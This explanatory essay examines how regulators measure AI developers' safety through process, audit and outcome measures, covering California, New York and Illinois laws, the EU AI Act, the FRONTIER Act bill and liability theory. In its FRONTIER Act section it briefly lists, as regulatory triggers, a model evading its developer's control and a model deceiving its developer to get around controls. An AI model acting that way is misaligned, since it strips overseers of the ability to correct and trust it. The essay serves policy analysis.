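# Process and audit measures as proxies for harm in regulating AI developers

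## What can a regulator measure about an AI developer?

Regulation of AI developers, the companies that build systems such as the model behind ChatGPT, aims to reduce downstream harm. This is the injury, loss or damage that people suffer from the development or use of an AI system. A regulator can seldom observe this harm when it has to act, but it can read a developer's published safety policy, the results of tests on a new model, or an outside auditor's opinion of the company's controls. Each of these is a proxy, a measure used in place of the quantity someone cares about.

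Harm also takes many forms. *Name it to tame it*, a paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident to include injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of laws that protect labour and intellectual property, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A regulator can add up money lost or people affected, but psychological harm and damage to a reputation are much harder to quantify. There is also no obvious way to combine different kinds of harm, such as a wrongful arrest and a power cut, into one total.

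### The chain from decision to harm

Health care researchers worked on a similar problem decades earlier. In 1966 Avedis Donabedian, a physician and researcher, proposed three categories of measure for the quality of care. They are still the standard categories in *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Structural measures describe what a hospital has, such as its ratio of staff to patients. Process measures describe what it does, such as the percentage of diabetic patients whose blood sugar it tested and controlled. Outcome measures describe what happened to its patients, such as how many died as a result of surgery. Donabedian expected good structures to promote good processes, and good processes to drive better outcomes, according to *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery*, a systematic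 review.

Most publicly reported measures of hospital quality are process measures. Outcomes depend on many factors outside a hospital's control, as AHRQ points out. For example, a hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths.

The chain from a decision to harm is longer for an AI developer than for a hospital, because other people usually use the developer's product before it hurts anyone. The table traces the chain from one decision, how much safety testing to give a new model before release, and lists one measure for each link.

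| Link | A measure a regulator could read | Who produces it | When it appears after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Share of computing power that the developer sets aside for safety testing | The developer, in internal budgets | Almost at once |
| Processes | Log of the tests that staff ran | The developer | As the work proceeds, before release |
| Properties of the model as tested | Share of dangerous requests that the model refuses | The developer or an outside tester | When testing ends, usually before release |
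| Exposure in use | Number of people who use the model for a given purpose | The developer, or companies that build the model into their own products | From release onwards |
| Incidents and near misses | Number of events that people report | Users, victims, companies, journalists | Any time after first use |
| Harm | Official finding on what caused an injury or death | Accident investigators, coroners, courts | Often a year or more after the event itself |

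The delays are rough estimates and depend mainly on when each link occurs relative to release. The measures in the upper rows are available early, when a regulator could still change something, but many steps have to go right before a budget item prevents an injury. The measures in the lower rows are closer to the harm the regulator cares about, but are available only after it has happened.

A process measure records the resources a developer uses or the processes it follows, such as the staff it assigns, the tests it runs, the documents it writes and the safety procedures it follows. The most visible document is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Budgets and test logs mostly stay inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of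 the leading AI companies, lists the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews among the non-public information that auditors should have. Without such access, a regulator has to rely on the developer's own account of how much it spends on safety.

A test result describes the model itself, but only the version tested and only under the conditions of the test. A regulator can learn a lot from testing a narrow product. A car's AI-assisted brakes can take the same test as any other brakes, as Coglianese and Crum note in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), whereas a general-purpose model is harder to test because its uses vary so much. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an analysis of existing measures for AI ethics evaluations, found that they cluster on a few principles and a limited set of well-established hazards, and that the field lacks clear criteria for what level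 of a measurement indicates a hazard, or a severe one. If, hypothetically, a model refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests in a test, its safety would depend on what the other three requests were and how many people would make them.

The harm a flaw can do depends partly on exposure, meaning how widely the model is used. A flaw that harms nobody in an unused model may matter a great deal in one with a hundred million users. Developers that run a model on their own servers can log its use. Developers that publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, let anyone run a copy and have no log of how those copies are used. Exposure can also begin before the public gets access. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even from a model that the company never deploys externally.

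Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the steps from hazard to harm. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as a chatbot's tendency to give wrong drug doses. It becomes a situation when the system interacts with an outside environment, as when a nurse asks for a dose. If the nurse spots the error, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have caused serious harm but did not. If the patient takes the dose and falls ill, it is a harm event. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for an event that is only potentially harmful, so two regulators using different definitions could correctly report different numbers of incidents for the same hospital ward over the same year.

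Even with a settled definition of harm, someone has to decide which cases meet it. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of voluntary submissions. To separate AI harm from other kinds, its *CSETv1 Charts* defines AI harm as requiring, among other elements, an entity that experienced the harm and a direct link between the harm and an AI system. In an older coding of 100 cases from the database, the coders judged that 41 had caused harm and 15 were near misses. For the other 44, the answer was unclear or unknown, even though the events were prominent enough for someone to write up. The sample is small and depends on what people chose to submit, so these proportions can't be generalized to all AI systems.

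Official findings on serious harm can be much more thorough, but they are slow and seldom identify a single cause. Coglianese and Crum describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the street at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. US accident investigators published their report in 2019. The findings took even longer in their other case, in which a 14-year-old girl in London took her own life in November 2017 after social media algorithms had recommended content about suicide and self-harm to her. A coroner named social media as a contributing factor only years later. By the time such findings appear, a company may have replaced the software several times.

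### What an audit can check

An audit measure is a finding, by someone outside the team being examined, on whether a developer's claims, controls or systems meet a stated standard. Auditors can examine any link of the chain, for example by counting the test staff, reading the logs or rerunning the tests. The value of their findings as evidence about harm depends on which of three easily confused questions they answered.

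Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that shows this ability.

- **Existence:** is there such a document, and does it cover what the rules require?
- **Compliance:** did the staff run the tests on this model, and would the company have held it back?
- **Effectiveness:** does following the procedure make the system safer than it would otherwise be?

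Inspectors in older industries mostly check whether a company has a safety plan and follows it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) reports that, under US rules on accidental releases of hazardous chemicals, federal and state inspectors can arrive unannounced to check whether a plant has a proper risk management plan and has followed it. Meat inspectors can go somewhat further, because they may take their own samples and measurements as well as read a processor's safety plan and records. A clean sample is stronger evidence about the meat than about the plan, since the meat might have been clean without the plan.

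Showing that a procedure is effective requires comparing outcomes with and without it. Donabedian's framework includes this requirement. As AHRQ describes it, the framework assesses quality by elements of structure or process "with proven connections to key outcomes of interest". Proof of such connections is currently the weakest part of the case for AI. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on regulating the most advanced AI systems, bases its advice on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still nascent. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a developer with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If best practice turns out not to prevent much harm, a company can honestly meet all three standards without becoming safer.

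Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and users change how they use it. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it is valid and expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

### Three kinds of regulation

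The measures a regulator uses depend partly on how lawmakers wrote the rule. Prescriptive regulation names the action that a firm must take. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a US study of safety rules in dangerous industries, gives the example of a requirement to install a hazard warning sign with a certain colour scheme. An inspector can verify compliance by looking at the sign.

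Outcome-based regulation sets a result to be achieved, or penalizes harm, and leaves the method to the firm. For example, a cleaner may put a sign next to a wet floor because the building's owner would be liable if a visitor slipped, even if no rule mentions signs. The National Academies use "outcome-based" only for liability and general duties, and use "performance-based" for narrower targets, such as showing that everyone can leave a building within a designated time. The wider sense of "outcome-based" includes both, but they differ in how close they come to harm. A good time in an evacuation drill is still a proxy for getting out of a fire.

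Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. For example, rules the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 require meat and poultry processors to identify what could go wrong at each stage of production, find the points where they can control it, set their own limit for each point, and decide in advance what to do when a reading exceeds the limit. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the change partly to the failure of the older "poke and sniff" method, in which inspectors looked at carcasses and smelled them, because microbes are hard to detect that way. They conclude that management-based rules can work well where firms differ a lot from one another and where a regulator would find it relatively difficult to monitor the final product.

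Coglianese and Crum think AI fits that description because the outputs of concern can be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They already find management-based elements in the European Union's AI Act. One alternative is a broad duty such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", a sample wording in *From Principles to Rules*, but this gives developers little certainty and is costly to enforce. Another is a rule that developers must follow a specified test protocol, which is easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking.

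Regulators turn to management-based rules because outputs are hard to observe, but the same difficulty makes it hard to find out whether the plans companies write under these rules work. Food is easier to inspect because a laboratory can test a sample for bacteria. A regulator reviewing an AI developer's risk plan has no equally direct check for most of the harms the plan covers, so it relies on process and audit measures instead, and companies soon learn which measures matter to the regulator.

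Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people gain from scoring well on it. Safety regulators know the problem by other names. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019), a presentation to advisers of the US pipeline regulator, listed "teaching to the test" and gaming among the possible drawbacks of performance-based rules.

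If a regulator starts to count safety staff, a developer might respond by doubling the number. That should reduce harm if the new staff find dangerous flaws and the company fixes them, but not if they spend their days rewriting documents for the regulator. The regulator needs to know what happens when a company changes the number on purpose. Evidence that developers with large safety teams had caused less harm in the past would not help much, because cautious companies might hire more safety staff and also release less dangerous models.

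The regulator may also see only the flattering numbers, or none at all. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information, and that public information rarely has enough detail to show whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. So the questions to ask about any process or audit measure are whether it moves with harm when the developer acts on it, and who decides whether the regulator sees it.

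## What do current AI laws measure?

By December 2026, three US states had passed safety laws for developers of the most capable AI models, and the European Union could fine such developers under its AI Act. A bill was pending in Congress, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Most of these instruments penalize a developer for failing to publish a safety framework, failing to follow it, or lying about it. The developer writes most of that framework itself. None of the instruments requires a regulator to wait until someone is hurt, but few let a regulator penalize a developer just for having safeguards that are too weak.

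| Instrument | What it observes | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What triggers a penalty | Must harm occur first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Safety framework, reports on new models, risk assessments, incident reports | Mostly the developer; the state lists the topics | State attorney general | Failing to publish, to follow the framework, to report, or to tell the truth | No |
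| RAISE Act, New York (takes effect January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Mostly the developer | State attorney general | Breach of similar duties | No |
| SB 315, Illinois (takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028) | The same, plus a yearly audit of compliance | Mostly the developer | Independent auditor and state attorney general | Breach of similar duties, or of the duty to get an audit | No |
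| SB 813, California (bill, as introduced in 2025) | Whether a model meets a private body's safety standard | Private body that the attorney general approves | The same private body | Falling short costs the developer its certificate | No |
| AB 1405, California (bill, as introduced in 2025) | Registration and conduct of AI auditors | The state | A state agency | Aimed at auditors, not developers | No |
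| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Model evaluations, reduction of risk, security, incident reports | The Act; developers fill in the limits under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office | Breach of a duty, or refusing information or access | No |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress (bill) | Framework, audits, incident reports, adequacy of safeguards | The developer, above a federal minimum | Auditors, licensed verifiers, Commerce Department | Breach of publishing, reporting or audit duties, or of an emergency order | No |
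| White House accord (signed September 2026) | Internal controls, outside audit, board committee | The companies that signed | Outside auditor, and an overseer whom the president chooses | No legal penalty | No |

The main exceptions to the pattern are the European duty to reduce risk, the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, and SB 813, under which someone other than the developer would write the standard.

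### What counts as a catastrophe

The American laws have a much narrower target than downstream harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to happen in one of these ways:

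- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill takes much of this from state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws.

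The self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona would fall far below this threshold. A hypothetical chatbot that gave fatally wrong drug doses to 60 patients in 60 hospitals would not meet it either, because the deaths would be 60 separate incidents and none would involve a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. These laws therefore do not cover most of the injuries that an AI system could plausibly cause this year, although ordinary lawsuits and other statutes may still cover them.

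The death toll is also part of a forecast. An official can check whether the developer assessed the risk and published the assessment, but cannot check the forecast by counting deaths.

### Three states, one template

California went first, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, developers must also post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents.

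The law lists the subjects that a framework has to address, including how the developer protects its model weights and which capability thresholds it uses, but it lets the developer set those thresholds. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that could help a biology student make a dangerous virus, while another promises to hold back only a model that could make the virus with no human help. Both companies can comply with the law. The company with the weaker promise is less likely to break it, so the more dangerous developer might have fewer recorded violations.

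The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to follow the framework, but not choosing a lax threshold. California's initial proposals would also have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the 2025 bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This rule would have covered the model as well as the paperwork, though a developer could have avoided it by judging its own model leniently. Lawmakers amended the act before it took effect.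 The amended act uses the same core template as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and SB 53 has no such prohibition. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) gives the act's start date as January 1, 2027, and its revenue threshold as $500 million, the same as California's.

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, adds an audit requirement. From January 1, 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) found the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, with the audit as the prominent exception. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documents that developers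 write about themselves to independent verification. A first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

This is a real improvement, because a state attorney general has few ways to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised. But the audit measures compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a yearly check on whether developers meet their obligations. An auditor could truthfully report that the company with the lax virus threshold had fully followed its framework. The audits also require expertise, which the field has about a year and a half to build before they start in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

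Nobody who suffers harm can sue under any of the three laws. MultiState notes that only each state's attorney general can enforce them.

Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations that set safety standards and certify models against them. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Developers would no longer have written their own standards, although they could have chosen which organization to apply to. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not have measured anything about developers, but was meant to make audit findings more credible, which matters more once a state like Illinois requires audits.

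### Duties to report incidents

Unlike the other duties, the duty to report incidents concerns events in the world. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California generally allows 15 days, with the same 24-hour limit for imminent danger.

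Definitions matter here as much as deadlines. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk

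Only the last of these requires an injury or damage, so developers would have to report many near misses under the bill. California's list looks similar, but it counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if death or bodily injury results. If a thief copied a model's weights and had not yet used them, the developer would have to report the theft under the federal bill but not under SB 53's definition.

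In each case the penalty is for failing to report. Under these provisions, a developer could owe $1 million for hiding one serious incident but would owe nothing for having ten and reporting them all on time. This is a sensible way to encourage honesty, since a fine for each incident would give companies a reason to keep quiet. But it means the one part of these laws that comes close to measuring harm does not penalize it. How much a regulator can learn about a developer's safety from the reports is a separate question, because the number of reported incidents depends heavily on who looks for them and how hard.

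### Europe's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws. It includes large-scale effects on public health, public security and fundamental rights, with no minimum number of deaths.

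Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Cooley groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws as rules that make developers assess and disclose how they manage risk. That description is fair, but the duty to mitigate requires more than disclosure. In principle, the European Commission could fine a developer that had published a framework and followed it, for doing too little about the risk.

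In practice the difference may be smaller. Most large developers rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, and its safety and security chapter closely resembles the state laws. A company that signs the Code writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and sends a report on each new model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The AI Office can object to the level of risk a company chooses, but it has to argue that the level is wrong, which is much harder than showing that a document is missing.

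The Commission's power to fine these developers began on August 2, 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation amounts to at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to need an audit. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can evaluate models itself, so the AI Office doesn't have to rely entirely on what the developer chooses to write.

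### The FRONTIER Act

The most elaborate scheme is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which is still a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It sets separate duties for developers of different sizes, and each larger group must also meet the smaller groups' duties.

A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It would also have to hire a third party each year to report "whether the large frontier developer has substantially complied" with that framework. This is the Illinois model, with two differences. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The audit report would also have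 to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for the framework have any real power.

The bill also prohibits false statements in the report a developer publishes with each new model. A developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" the subjects the report must cover. The bill exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

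The FRONTIER Act would require "very large" developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a federal licence, to judge at least every six months whether their safeguards are adequate. Developers count as very large if they have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. The Act counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a fairly high chance of killing people. This standard comes closer to measuring effectiveness than anything in the state laws, but it is very hard to apply because the verifier must estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against uncertain benefits.

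An unfavourable answer has mild consequences for the developer. Suppose a verifier finds a company's safeguards against biological misuse inadequate and recommends five fixes. The company has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough, which the company sends to the Under Secretary. If the company makes only two of the five fixes and admits it, it has probably broken no rule that carries a fine under this part of the bill. The fines are for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, missing a report or misrepresenting the facts. The company could still owe a penalty if its own framework had promised the other three fixes, or if the framework fell below the federal minimum.

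The verifier has more to lose. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored good advice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this kind of verification, praised the power to revoke licences and asked for more ways to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

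The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The power depends on the danger of the model itself, so a perfect compliance record would be no defence. A risk that is serious but not imminent would still be handled through reports and recommendations.

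In September, Obernolte hoped the bill would get a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, so any new version will probably start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

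The rewrite matters most for the states. As introduced, the bill would bar them from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive under the outline Trahan released on November 19. The full text was not yet public at the end of November. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

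People disagree less about audits than about which government should require them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed mandatory third-party reviews. At the conference Saxena covered, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that disclosure, transparency and audits had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. One likely reason is that people can agree to an audit without agreeing on how safe a model has to be.

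### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord that relies on the same measures as the statutes. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

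There is a reasonable case for this design. The companies could start at once, without waiting for Congress to vote on the FRONTIER Act, and they can change their controls as their models change. A board committee also makes particular directors responsible for safety, so they can't easily claim that it was someone else's job.

However, these arguments support letting companies design their own controls, which the state laws already do. They do not justify letting a company abandon those controls without penalty. The companies most likely to keep such a promise would have hired an auditor anyway, and developers outside the six have promised nothing. From 2028, a large developer that refuses an audit in Illinois will risk a small fine, while a company that drops its auditor under the accord will risk bad publicity if anyone notices.

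## Why not judge developers by the harm they cause?

Most AI safety laws penalize a developer for what it fails to publish, follow or report, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The laws are meant to reduce harm, so a regulator could in principle instead count the injuries that each developer's models cause and penalize the companies with the worst records.

### The case for outcomes

The most obvious advantage of outcome-based regulation is that it targets the injuries and losses people care about. A developer that fully complied with a lax safety framework would still be liable if someone used its model to make a virus.

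Outcome-based rules also let the company decide how to prevent harm, and it usually knows its models far better than any official does. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this matters especially for AI because the known safety techniques may not be good enough. A developer that has followed every best practice should sometimes still keep its model off the market, and he thinks it will do so only if it faces the prospect of paying for the harm.

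Outcomes are also harder to fake. Coglianese and Crum (2025) warn in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that firms may find ways to score well on a required test while doing less about the real problem. Hospitals, police forces and insurers record injuries for their own reasons, so if those injuries can be linked to a product, the company would find it hard to bring the number down without making the product safer.

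Courts already judge developers partly by outcomes. Under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company could be liable for negligence even if no statute mentions computer worms. The paper argues that courts can adapt well to new technology because they decide each case after the harm has happened, and that an industry would find it harder to influence many state courts than one agency. Courts also typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, which gives developers a reason to do more than the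 rules require.

Negligence law judges conduct as well as harm. Weil points out that when a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably not be liable if a user got around the model's safeguards to run a huge scam. Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, as people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite already do. Courts could in theory impose this without new legislation, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are generally quite hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability.

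Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way to use outcomes without waiting for lawsuits. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the developers that such a scheme could regulate.) It has four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences, and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.
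3. Each company must hire a licensed regulator, but can switch to another one.
4. The government keeps measuring the outcome, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, since they would all have to meet the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope this would attract investment in better methods, such as software that spots risky behaviour in data from the cars. Elected governments would decide how much harm is acceptable, a choice that current technical standards often leave to the company. For example, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, a business sets its own objectives for responsible AI and then takes steps towards them.

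Hadfield and Clark admit that their scheme could fail if there are too few developers to support several competing regulators, or if governments don't pay for proper oversight. It also needs a government that can measure the outcome in step 4. I expect measuring it to be the hardest part for catastrophic harm from AI models.

### What a clean record can show

The disasters that the American laws target have not happened so far, and a regulator might take a developer's clean record as evidence of safety. The rule of three shows how strong that evidence is. If no events occur in n independent units of exposure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n events per unit.

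The derivation is short. Take one developer operating for one year as the unit, and suppose that catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of r per developer-year. The probability of seeing none in n developer-years is then e^(−rn). The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives rn ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n.

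For five developer-years without a catastrophe, the bound is 3/5, or 0.6 catastrophes per developer per year. At that rate, each developer would have a 45% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in any given year. There may be good reasons to think the true rate is much lower, such as the difficulty of making a biological weapon even with help, but the clean record alone can't show that it is.

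A regulator would need 300 developer-years to bring the bound down to 0.01 a year, which would take the six companies that signed the White House accord 50 years to accumulate. This estimate is optimistic because developer-years aren't really independent. Developers copy each other's techniques, so one kind of attack might get past all of their safeguards. Each year's record also covers only that year's models, so it may not apply to newer ones.

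A clean record is also a poor way to tell developers apart. Suppose, hypothetically, that a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a reckless one has a 10% chance. After five years, the careful developer has a 95% chance of a clean record and the reckless one has a 59% chance, so a regulator who looked only at catastrophes would usually see no difference between them.

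*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. A shuttle with a one in four chance of exploding on each flight would survive nine flights about 8% of the time, so the record alone could not rule out even a risk that large.

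### Delay and attribution

When harm does happen, the verdict may come too late to guide anyone. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a tort claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before then. A developer that released a model in 2026 might learn in 2032 what reasonable care had required, long after it had replaced the model. The threat of a long lawsuit can still make a company more careful, but it doesn't show a regulator which safety methods work.

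Harm can also be hard to trace to the developer. If a criminal uses a model to steal a woman's bank password, she may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. If she does, the developer can blame the supplier of the training data, the firm that adapted the model, or the criminal. Courts often excuse a defendant for misuse it could not have foreseen, and states may disagree about what an AI developer could foresee, just as they have disagreed about the liability of gun manufacturers for mass shootings.

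Some harms have no obvious plaintiff. Weil doubts that AI will do much damage through election interference or misinformation, but he accepts that nobody could bring a tort suit over such damage. He also describes a developer that helps other companies catch up by publishing information about its model, which leads its rivals to rush out new products carelessly. If one of those products hurts someone, the victim can't plausibly sue the developer that started the rush. A regulator that counted the harm caused by each developer would face the same problem, and would also have to adjust the counts for how many people use each model and what they use it for.

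### Harm too large to pay for

Liability deters a company by making it expect to pay, but no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the expected cost to the company is only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million.

Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk at a cost of $1 billion a year. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $250 million in expected damages, so a company that cared only about money would not adopt it. Insurance could raise the amount available to victims, but Weil thinks a disaster that killed a million people would exceed any plausible policy. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous damages unfair or bad for society.

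Money can't undo a death. People accept this limit for ordinary accidents partly because damages for one accident make the next less likely. This reasoning fails if the first accident is the one that matters most. Weil notes that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction. A lesser catastrophe could also stop the courts from working.

### Shavell's four conditions

Economists had worked out much of this problem decades before ChatGPT. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better. The last column of the table applies these factors to the kind of catastrophe that the American AI laws cover, and is a judgement rather than part of Shavell's analysis.

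| Factor | Favours liability when | Favours safety regulation when | Catastrophic harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies know more than the regulator | The regulator knows at least as much | Favours liability |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed what the company owns | Favours regulation |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify and sue the company | Harm is slow, widespread or hard to trace | Favours regulation |
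| Administrative cost | Courts rarely have to act, because harm is rare | Officials can check compliance cheaply | Unclear |

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical tort, while activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. Catastrophic risk from AI looks more like the second group, except that developers know much more than regulators. Management-based regulation partly gets around this gap by drawing on the company's own knowledge.

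In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell used a formal model of accidents and found that combining regulation with liability for harm is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view of AI. They would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, but would keep tort law as a supplement.

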